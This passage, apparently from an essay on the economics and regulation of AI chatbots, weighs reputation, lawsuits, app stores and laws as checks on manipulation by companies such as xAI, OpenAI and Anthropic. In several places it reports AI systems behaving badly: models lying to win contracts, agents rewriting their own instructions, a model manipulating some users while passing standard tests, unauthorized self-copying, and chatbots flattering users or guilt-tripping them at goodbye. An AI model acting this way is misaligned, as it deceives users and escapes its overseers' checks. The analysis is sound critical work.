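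Maarten Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich answered in *The Selfish Machine* that AI resembles a domesticated animal, because people decide which models to copy and choose obedient and helpful ones. Both agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. They think AI development is moving toward ecosystem scenarios, and they worry about how fast AI could evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could pass on traits it acquires and improve itself by design, instead of waiting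 for useful random mutations. The agents that rewrote their own bidding instructions did something close to this, since anyone could copy the improved instructions into another agent.

Müller and colleagues write that even if AI companies select for docile models, the platforms that use them may select for engagement. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes this and replies that a company that selects for engagement is still a breeder, like a tobacco company that designs cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. In his view, people may suffer because of the company's pursuit of profit, not because of any interest of the AI's own. The two sides largely agree that markets can favor manipulative products. They disagree about whether it helps to call such products selfish, and about how close AI is to escaping human control.

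Boudry also finds it reassuring that many different people select AIs. Thousands of owners with different tastes bred dogs into many different shapes, so Boudry expects varied demands to make it less likely that all AIs develop the same selfish character. This argument holds only if the people selecting AIs want different things. If the makers of a homework helper, a companion app and a search assistant all keep the versions that bring users back most often, they are selecting for the same trait.

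Pilgrim and colleagues set the prices in the arithmetic market and copied the agents themselves, so it was a breeder scenario. Yet in the length market they bred agents that were almost always wrong. People who control reproduction can still get a trait they did not choose if it accompanies one they did, and they will find out only if they check for it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that as AI systems grow more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behavior alone, and that tests of behavior can miss rare but catastrophic failures. The model that manipulated 2% of users and scored normally on standard tests is a small example. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that judging by behavior involves some risk but points out that dog breeders also relied on behavior and appearance for millennia, without knowing genetics.

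Boudry also argues that today's language models do not deceive in the biological sense, because nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it fools anyone, whereas a moth whose wings fool predators leaves more offspring. This may be true of a single conversation, but it is less clear for a commercial product, because a company has a reason to keep and copy a version whose users return because it misled them. Boudry expects companies to select against deception, since they retrain models that they catch deceiving people. Retraining can remove deception that companies notice and want to stop, but not deception that they overlook or profit from.

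The two sides also differ over how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and argue that governments should not wait for proof, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization, though they accept that this behavior was not yet a product of evolution. Boudry objects that the principle does not account for the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, such as nuclear power, but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system is capable enough of evolving to need controls.

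Pilgrim and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Ramsey and Tao among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution. Its title, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, contradicts Hendrycks, who put selfishness at the center of the argument. The length market gives that position some support. None of its agents was pursuing an interest of its own or knew that there was anything to gain, yet they collected pay for answers that were nearly always wrong, which looks selfish.

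## Whether reputation punishes companies that push limits

In Ying and colleagues' simulation, the language models that lied to win contracts had no reputation to lose, because no client hired the same bidder twice. Real customers decide every month whether to stay, and they hear about companies from each other and from the news. When they learn of a company's misconduct, it may lose future profit, a loss called a reputational penalty. If the penalty is large and likely enough, even a company that cares only about money will avoid misconduct.

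### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest without courts. The managers in their model place no value on honesty itself, unlike the owners in Dewatripont and Tirole's. A seller promises a good product, but buyers can't judge its quality until they have paid. The seller can cheat by delivering something cheaper to make at the same price, but by the next period every buyer knows, and nobody trusts that seller again.

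The seller weighs the one-time gain from cheating against the profit from all its future honest sales. At an interest rate of 5% per period, a company that can earn $1 million a period by staying honest will cheat only if one period of cheating brings in more than $21 million. A company that only just covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so it always cheats, even though it is certain to be caught. Reputation therefore prevents cheating only if prices stay well above the costs a company could avoid by leaving the business. Klein and Leffler credit a version of this idea to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

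A chatbot company that manipulates its users may never face exposure, so the calculation needs a probability that the original model leaves out. Manipulation pays if:

monthly gain > monthly chance of exposure × future profit lost

Suppose manipulation adds $0.8 million a month and exposure would cost $30 million. Dividing 0.8 by 30 gives about 2.7%, so restraint pays only if the chance of exposure is above 2.7% a month. That is about 28% a year. The threshold depends heavily on how much the company has to lose:

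| Cost of exposure | Restraint pays if the monthly chance is above | Equivalent chance over a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.8% | 9% |
| $30 million | 2.7% | 28% |
| $10 million | 8% | 63% |

A startup that expects to run out of money in six months has almost nothing to lose, so the threat of exposure hardly affects it.

Klein and Leffler acknowledge that cheating is more profitable if buyers communicate poorly or forget, or if new customers who haven't heard about it keep arriving. They expect word to spread faster about large companies, because a buyer's friends and family are more likely to be customers too. This may help explain why OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update so quickly. But someone who uses a companion app with 50,000 users may not know any of the others, and may not want to talk about it.

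In the model, a cheating company also cannot come back under a new name. But the developer of a disgraced companion app could release much the same product with a different name and icon.

A good reputation can even make misconduct more profitable. In the model from *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015), star investment funds exploit their status by charging investors more and exposing them to hidden risks of rare, large losses. A trusted chatbot could be in a similar position, because people who think its advice is objective have less reason to check it.

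### Financial advisers who keep their customers

Many customers of American financial advisers don't check the advisers' public disciplinary records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015, using records from a database run by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Because not every entry indicates wrongdoing, they counted only six of the database's 23 categories as misconduct, including criminal offenses and disputes resolved in the customer's favor.

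One adviser in 13 had a record of misconduct, and the median settlement with a customer was $40,000. Employers took misconduct seriously, and about half of advisers left their firm within a year of it, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, so only about 28% of advisers who committed misconduct were out of the industry for at least a year.

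The 22 advisers do face a penalty, since their new firms tend to pay less. Yet past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and between a quarter and a third of advisers with records were repeat offenders.

Some firms seemed to specialize in advisers with misconduct records. Firms that hired more of them were also less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors rather than the very wealthy, and in counties with older or less educated populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms use a clean record to attract customers who check, while others serve people who don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. They acknowledge that the evidence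 for this explanation is not conclusive.

A split like this can weaken reputation over time. Suppose only 30% of an app's customers would ever hear of a scandal and leave. Exposure would then cost the company $9 million instead of $30 million, and manipulation would be profitable unless the monthly chance of exposure were above about 9%. After those customers leave, the remaining customers don't check, so a second scandal would cost the company even less.

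Chatbot users have no record to consult that is as complete as the one investors have. When a chatbot makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye, there is no $40,000 settlement to record.

### Grok's growth during a scandal

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, lets its chatbot Grok do things its main rivals avoid. Grok has companion characters, a "Spicy" mode that makes sexual images and videos, and an "Unhinged" voice mode with a combative personality. At the start of 2026, news broke that Grok would produce undressed images of people, including minors, on request. Kantrowitz (2026), in the newsletter Big Technology, notes that Grok's downloads surged at the same time.

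Other measures of Grok's use also rose. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports figures that SpaceX itself gave while preparing to go public. Aigazine reports estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives Grok's share of daily chatbot app users, which Kantrowitz describes as a United States figure.

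| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of Grok's features (SpaceX) | 89 million, end of 2025 | 117 million, end of March 2026 |
| Monthly users of the Grok app (Similarweb) | 47 million, December | 60 million, January |
| Monthly downloads (Similarweb) | 11 million, December | 16 million, January |
| Share of daily users (Apptopia) | 12%, December | 15.2%, January |

The scandal did not stop Grok from growing. It may even have helped, since the image tool and the publicity could have attracted people, but January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Comparing daily downloads with the dates of the news stories, and finding out how many new users tried the image tool, would help show how much of the growth came from the scandal.

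The effect of Grok's companions is even less clear. Grok's share of daily users rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later. xAI introduced the companions during that year, but it also released better models.

The app analytics company Sensor Tower later put Grok's share of monthly users worldwide below 5% at the end of May 2026, according to 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Sensor Tower's figures imply a total of about 2.4 billion users, counting someone who uses two assistants twice, and 5% of that is about 119 million. Grok could therefore have kept all the users it had in March and still have a share below 5%.

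In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheated buyer stops buying. The model fits the image scandal poorly because the harm was an externality, meaning that it fell on people other than the buyer and the seller. A woman whose photograph was altered may never have used Grok and so have no subscription to cancel, while the stranger who altered it got what he wanted. The company loses business only if users or advertisers care about what happens to others.

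Grok has gained users but has not earned much from them. *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 1.9 million people, or 1.6% of Grok's users, paid for a subscription, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. X and Grok together had about 6.3 million paying subscribers, according to Social Media Today, but about 4.4 million of them paid for X's premium plans. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X, had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion in 2025. By November 2026, a product called Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users, but Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*).

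SpaceX warned investors in its IPO filing that Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes could cause regulatory and reputational trouble, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* adds that the company had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, some of them connected with Grok's images. Investors still valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion in June, and the reserve is about 0.03% of that. The valuation might have been higher without the scandal, and SpaceX also has a profitable satellite business. But the equities analyst Keith Snyder estimated that xAI accounted for 71% of SpaceX's market value, so investors evidently still considered xAI valuable.

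SpaceX can also earn money from its AI investment without Grok. Klein and Leffler distinguish assets that lose their value when customers leave, such as a brand, from assets that a company can put to another use. Only the first kind gives the company a reason to protect its reputation. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That includes income from leasing out computing power and from Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought, so it is weak evidence of Grok's popularity. If every Grok user left, SpaceX could lease out the computers that had served them. Its computing customers include Google and Anthropic, two of Grok's rivals.

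### What business customers punish

Business customers can detect a bad chatbot more easily than consumers can. An insurer can run 1,000 old claims through two models, count each model's errors and buy the better one. The count would include cases where a model accepted a claimant's mistaken account because it tends to agree with everyone.

Businesses have largely stayed away from Grok. Osmonbekov cites figures from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks AI adoption, showing that 3% of businesses used xAI's products in June 2026, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Among consumers, however, Grok had recently passed Claude in daily users of chatbot apps in the United States, according to Kantrowitz.

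This could mean that businesses punish permissive conduct and consumers do not, but there are simpler explanations. Snyder thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have more sophisticated models, so customers have little reason to choose Grok. Grok's place inside X also brings it consumers but not corporate contracts. Osmonbekov quotes four outside experts on why Grok struggles to sell subscriptions or win businesses. They mention the quality of the model, how useful it is for regular work and how generous a free version should be, but none mentions the image scandal.

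That is weak evidence about what buyers weigh, since none of the four was describing their own purchase. A better test would follow Ramp's figures month by month. If the scandal put businesses off, xAI's adoption should have fallen after January relative to its previous trend, without much change in the quality of its models. A survey that asked purchasing managers to choose between hypothetical products could also show how much accuracy they would give up for a cleaner reputation.

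Business customers may not object to manipulation that works in their favor. A retailer that rents an AI sales assistant will complain if the assistant flatters its staff into mistakes, but may be pleased if it persuades shoppers to buy things they don't need, as long as few of them return the goods. The models that El and Zou trained to write sales pitches would appeal to such a retailer. Careful testing then makes the problem worse, because the retailer can identify the most persuasive model.

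Anthropic is the strongest example of a company that promotes its restraint and grows. According to its securities filing of November 2, 2026, its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its promise to keep advertising out of Claude may have cost it some revenue, but it did not prevent this twelvefold increase.

Restraint may not have caused the growth. Anthropic published the promise in February 2026, but its revenue was already rising fast. It took in more in the third quarter of 2025 than in the first half of that year. Much of its income comes from businesses, which want models that write working code and would not expect advertisements in them. If Claude is better at that work, Anthropic would have grown under almost any policy on flattery or ads.

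Anthropic's conduct can also differ from its marketing. Rozado found more flattery in a newer Claude model, and customers do not appear to have left because of it. The company still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so its growth does not yet show that restraint can be profitable.

Separating the effect of a company's restraint from the effect of its model's quality would require a permissive company with an excellent model, or a restrained one with a mediocre model. OpenAI comes closest to the first. It has sold ads in ChatGPT since February, and in June as many businesses used its products as Anthropic's. Advertising to consumers has evidently not ruined OpenAI's standing with businesses, though it might have had more business customers without the ads.

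### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's decline in market share coincided with the arrival of ads in the product, according to Ferra.ru's *Доля ChatGPT на рынке ИИ-помощников впервые упала ниже 50%* (2026). Its share was above 50% until January 2026 and had dropped to 46.4% by the end of May, according to Sensor Tower. Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%.

But ChatGPT was losing share long before the ads began. According to Apptopia, its share of chatbot app users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, about two percentage points a month. The two firms measure different things, so their levels are not comparable, but the fall after the ads began does not look unusually fast. Fortune (2026) reports that visits to ChatGPT's website also fell by 5.6% in December 2025, while visits to Gemini's rose by 28.4%.

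In March, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon that angered many people, while Anthropic publicly opposed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Some users may have switched because of this, which further complicates the comparison. Any who did were punishing a decision that was in the news, which is much easier to react to than a change in how a chatbot words its answers.

ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in February to more than 1.2 billion in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A product can lose market share without losing users if its rivals grow faster.

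Ads posed little financial risk to OpenAI. Before the holidays, they were earning revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, so the company would have lost money on them only if they drove away more than about 4% of its other revenue. Much of that other revenue comes from businesses, which have little reason to care about ads in the free version.

Free users have even less influence individually. OpenAI's $2 billion in ad revenue comes to about $1.67 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, though not all of them see ads. If Anthropic lost one business customer paying $100,000 a year, it would lose about as much as OpenAI would lose in ad revenue from 60,000 average users. Still, ads give OpenAI a small reason to keep free users that it did not have when it paid for their computing and got no immediate income in return.

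Ads also create a second group of customers, whose interests differ from those of users. OpenAI pitches ChatGPT to advertisers as a place where people compare options and make decisions. Advertisers can count the sales each campaign produces, but a user who gets slightly biased advice about a mattress has no similar way to detect the bias. OpenAI could earn an excellent reputation with advertisers through conduct that would harm its reputation with users if they could see it.

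OpenAI argues that ads help it offer a free version to more than a billion people. Many of them could not pay for a subscription and may reasonably prefer a chatbot with ads to none. ChatGPT has carried ads for less than a year, so any damage to users' trust has had little time to show.

### Which promises outsiders can check

When a company publishes a promise about its conduct, critics can judge it against that promise. In terms of Klein and Leffler's condition, the company then loses more if it is exposed, but the promise does little to make exposure more likely unless outsiders can tell when the company breaks it.

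Anthropic's promise not to put ads in Claude is easy to check. If an ad appeared, users would almost certainly post screenshots of it the same day. A secret payment to recommend one brand of running shoe would be much harder to detect. A tester would have to ask for recommendations hundreds of times and compare the answers with those of other models, and even then a preference for one brand might come from the training data.

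OpenAI says it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent, but this is a claim about its internal decisions, which usage figures don't reveal. Sensor Tower expected people to spend about 36 billion hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026, roughly twice as many as a year earlier. The total would look the same whether companies had aimed for it or had merely made their products more useful. The public learned how Facebook weighed comments against the quality of its feed from internal documents that journalists obtained more than three years after the company changed its ranking.

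Outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, the company's public description of how they should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. This may improve the models' behavior, but it makes compliance harder to check. An outsider can count how often a chatbot breaks a rule against ending answers with a teaser, but honest outsiders could disagree about whether a teaser shows a lack of care.

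Tests of specific behavior avoid some of this difficulty. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to the wellness app Flourish and got no manipulative replies. If Flourish had manipulated users in 1.5% of goodbyes or more, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting no manipulative replies. This is good evidence for a small app, but the same result for a product the size of ChatGPT would leave room for a 1% rate, which could still mean 12 million manipulative replies a week if each user said goodbye once.

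Such a test also covers only the version the tester got. During an A/B test, other users may be talking to a different model.

Companies' statements to investors are often more informative than their statements to users, because misleading investors carries legal risks. SpaceX's filing described the Spicy mode as a danger to the company's reputation, which companies don't usually tell users about a feature. But filings cover what could hurt shareholders. Flattery that makes users slightly worse at judging their own quarrels may never cost shareholders money, so it might never appear in a filing.

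To properly check a company's promise about engagement, an outsider would need to see which measurements the company uses to decide whether to launch a new model, and what it did when those measurements conflicted. OpenAI published such an account for GPT-4o, but only after users had noticed the model's flattery.

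## How laws, lawsuits and app stores change what pays

Unlike customers who cancel their subscriptions, courts can make a company hand over launch tests and internal messages that it would never publish by choice. They can also make it pay for harm to people who never used its product, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered.

A legal penalty enters the condition for misconduct alongside the damage to reputation. Manipulation pays if:

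monthly gain > monthly chance of exposure × (future profit lost + legal penalty)

In the earlier example, manipulation brought in $0.8 million a month and exposure cost $30 million in lost business. If exposure also leads to $50 million in damages, the company loses $80 million in total, and manipulation is unprofitable once the monthly chance of exposure passes 1%.

The penalty deters less if courts seldom impose it or the company cannot pay it:

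| What exposure costs | Restraint pays if the monthly chance is above | Equivalent chance over a year |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million in lost business | 2.7% | 28% |
| $30 million in lost business and $50 million in damages | 1% | 11% |
| $30 million in lost business and a one-in-five chance of $50 million in damages | 2% | 22% |
| The whole value of a $20 million startup | 4% | 39% |

The startup can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of $50 million in damages deters it no more than the threat of $20 million.

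### Why a rule for everyone is different

A rule that applies to the whole market also reduces how many users a company loses when it stops coaxing them. Suppose a chatbot company that stops on its own loses 5% of its users to rivals that still coax theirs. If a law makes every company stop, those users have no coaxing chatbot to move to. Some may use chatbots less, but the company does not fall behind its rivals.

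Similarly, a shoe manufacturer in Shleifer's example who dislikes child labor can afford to hire adults once competitors have to hire them too.

However, the rule has to cover nearly every competitor. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a single profit-seeking entrant could force a market of nonprofits to lower their standards to its own when competition was intense. One chatbot beyond the law's reach could have the same effect if users want what it offers and can easily find it.

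### What the main laws forbid

Three laws approach the problem differently. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, deals mainly with disclosure and suicide. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans certain kinds of replies to minors. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans harmful manipulation by any AI system.

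| | California, SB 243 | New York, S9051-B | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Most chatbots that give ongoing, adaptive replies | Any AI system |
| People protected | All users, with extra duties toward known minors | Under-18s, and adults whose age the company has not checked | Everyone |
| Main rules | Say that the chatbot is AI if users might be misled; have a suicide protocol | No use of 12 "unsafe" features, including flattery | No manipulative techniques that distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |
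| Who can act | Anyone the violation injures | State attorney general | Public authorities |
| Penalty | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and surrender of profits | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | February 2025 |

SB 243 does little to restrict manipulation. An operator can let its chatbot beg users to stay and still comply, provided it has made the required disclosures and has a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. In the farewell experiment, the most effective reply kept people talking for about a minute and a half, so a reminder would seldom appear in that time.

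James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "heavily watered down". The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports an estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against this and similar bills.

The $1,000 minimum could still matter, because someone harmed by a chatbot may have no financial loss to prove in court. At that minimum, 50,000 violations would bring $50 million in damages. But each person who sues must show a real injury, and feeling guilty may not be enough.

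In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for known minors with a stricter law, SB 1119. According to the legislature's summaries on CalMatters (2026), starting in July 2027 operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. They must also submit to independent audits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) adds that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

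SB 1119 applies when a company decides which product changes to release. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update because users in an A/B test liked it. Under the law, a company would have to document the risks to children before releasing an update that substantially modified a companion chatbot, even if the update tested well. But legislators removed several parts of the bill. One draft imposed a general duty to prevent unreasonable risks to minors, let injured children seek punitive damages, and required auditors to send every report to the attorney general. The final summary mentions neither the duty nor punitive damages, and the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

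### New York's ban on flattering children

New York's law comes closest to explicitly banning boundary-pushing behavior. With minors, chatbots may not use flattery, sycophancy or emotional appeals, claim to have human emotions, or suggest that they have a personal relationship with the user. They also may not bring up personal matters that a child mentioned more than twelve hours earlier, encourage the child to keep conversations secret, or pursue engagement in ways that override their own safety guardrails.

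*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the law's sponsor objected in a memo to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside. The line "I exist solely for you, remember?" would almost certainly break the law. The "one more thing" reply might not, because it contains no flattery and claims no feelings or relationship. The ban on pursuing engagement applies only when a safety guardrail gives way. New York may therefore have banned the guilt-inducing goodbyes that make people want to quit anyway, while leaving the most effective tactic legal. The attorney general can ban more features, but only ones that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

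The law covers general assistants as well as companion apps but exempts narrow uses such as customer service. A company must give every user the restricted version unless it has checked that the user is an adult, and a user's own claim to be over 18 does not count.

At the maximum rate, 2,000 violations would cost $50 million. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm it trained on them, which could cost an AI developer far more than a fine.

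However, only the attorney general can sue. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, an earlier version let harmed users sue and presumed that the chatbot had played a role in the harm unless the company proved otherwise. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that private lawsuits would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". Without private lawsuits, the chance of a penalty depends on how many cases the attorney general's office has the time and will to bring.

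A weaker law has covered adults in New York since November 2025. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that companion apps must regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

### What Europe counts as harmful manipulation

The European ban protects adults too, but a regulator must prove that the company used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The regulator must also prove that the person made a decision they otherwise would not have made, and that this decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

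The farewell experiment suggests that a chatbot can make people stay when they meant to leave, but an extra minute and a half of conversation is not significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of how months of such conversations affect people. Harm would be much easier to show if sycophantic advice led someone to stop taking medication, though the regulator would still have to show that the flattery was a manipulative technique.

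Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It does not mention loneliness, which may or may not count as a social situation. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must judge case by case and that the European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding.

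According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulation applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for chatbots because training can produce one that coaxes users to stay when they say goodbye, even if no one at the company planned it.

The maximum fine, which *Chapter II* gives as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, is highest for large companies. A company with a turnover of $50 billion, about OpenAI's current annualized revenue, could be fined up to $3.5 billion. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a startup with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000.

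### Replika's fine and Character.AI's bankruptcy

Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on Replika in February 2023 and fined its maker, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, *AI*, Luka failed to establish a legal basis for using people's data, explain that use properly, or check users' ages. Luka had claimed to exclude minors but had no way to do so.

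Digital Policy Alert reports that Luka added age checks and made other corrections to Replika after the block, though the Italian authority still found the age checks deficient. None of the violations concerned emotional pressure, which De Freitas and colleagues later found in Replika's replies to users saying goodbye. The €5 million fine came 26 months after the block, and a company gaining $0.8 million a month from misconduct would make that much in about seven months.

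Several families sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI and Google then settled several lawsuits, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

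In October 2026, the company behind the popular companion app Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says the company, which had more than $50 million in debt, attributed its failure to high development costs. The limits on minors may also have reduced its number of users. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure the lawsuits caused.

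It is also unclear whether the market lost its most manipulative product. In tests by De Freitas and colleagues, Character.AI pressured departing users less than half as often as PolyBuzz or Talkie. Families sue over deaths and injuries they can connect to a product, so an app that puts more pressure on users may never face a lawsuit if they only become more isolated.

Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end the product either. Character.AI plans to keep operating while it looks for a buyer, and Disney has offered $20 million for a permanent license to Character.AI's technology. Disney has a valuable brand to protect, so it has more reason than a struggling startup to avoid another scandal. But the license is not exclusive, so a less careful company could buy one too.

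### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded $6 million, and a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (both 2026).

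Companies of that size can easily afford $6 million. The greater threat is that other plaintiffs will win with the same argument, since a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion. There is no evidence yet that either company made its platform less addictive because of the verdict. The damages award does not require the companies to redesign their platforms, and they may still win on appeal.

Lecher describes another California law from September 2026 that requires platforms to either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off altogether. The law applies without a jury having to link a design to one person's illness.

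### Investigations that have not reached a result

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

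The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a law on chatbots, and it can do so to protect adults as well as children. But safety incidents and privacy are different subjects from flattery, so its inquiry may never examine how chatbots keep their users.

Eight states sued OpenAI the same month, accusing the company of hurting children and deceiving adults in violation of state consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

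OpenAI had already developed stronger safeguards for teenagers. But in October, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and found that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

So far, the clearest product changes have been to age checks and minors' access. To find out whether laws also change flattery and coaxing, researchers could repeat the farewell test before and after New York's law takes effect on January 1, sending the same goodbyes from teenagers' accounts in New York and New Jersey. If manipulative replies became rarer only in New York, the law would be the likely cause.

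### App stores as private regulators

Apple and Google decide which apps most phone owners can easily install. Their rules apply to every competing app in their stores at once, and the two companies can enforce them without a trial.

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief estimated that Apple's changes would reduce Meta's revenue that year by about $10 billion, more than 1,600 times the Los Angeles award. An app gains little by ignoring the rule, because the iPhone withholds its advertising identifier until the user agrees. Companies can still try to recognize phones in other ways.

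App stores can also remove a whole category of product, as Apple's Chinese store did with the leading VPN apps. But a scandal does not always lead to removal. Grok evidently remained available during the scandal over its images, since its downloads rose.

App stores can police tracking more easily than flattery. A phone's software can block access to an identifier, but it cannot detect insincere praise or a manipulative goodbye. The model behind a chatbot usually runs on the company's servers, so the company can change how the chatbot behaves after the store has approved the app. A company whose app is removed from the store can also continue on a website. Apple takes a share of many subscriptions sold through iPhone apps, so it loses revenue if it removes a popular companion app.

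Age ratings are a milder tool. In 2025, Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, which lets parents block apps more precisely. A rating affects a company's income only if it keeps out people who would have used the app, and it gives the company no reason to treat its remaining users better.

App stores may matter more as a source of information about age. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires an app to request the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or the app store when the user downloads and opens it. A company that receives this information will find it hard to claim it did not know a user was 14.

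### Patchwork, vagueness and lost benefits

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues against many of these laws. It warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could leave companies with conflicting requirements that still fail to protect children. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective rules, but argues that bans, time limits and age checks for all users would cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults. Ambrose prefers parental controls and an optional setting on a child's device that would signal to apps that the user is underage.

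Ambrose also advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy". Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery is partly to blame, since people who received sycophantic advice became less willing to apologize. However, those experiments measured brief effects on judgment, and a law against flattery would have to define it.

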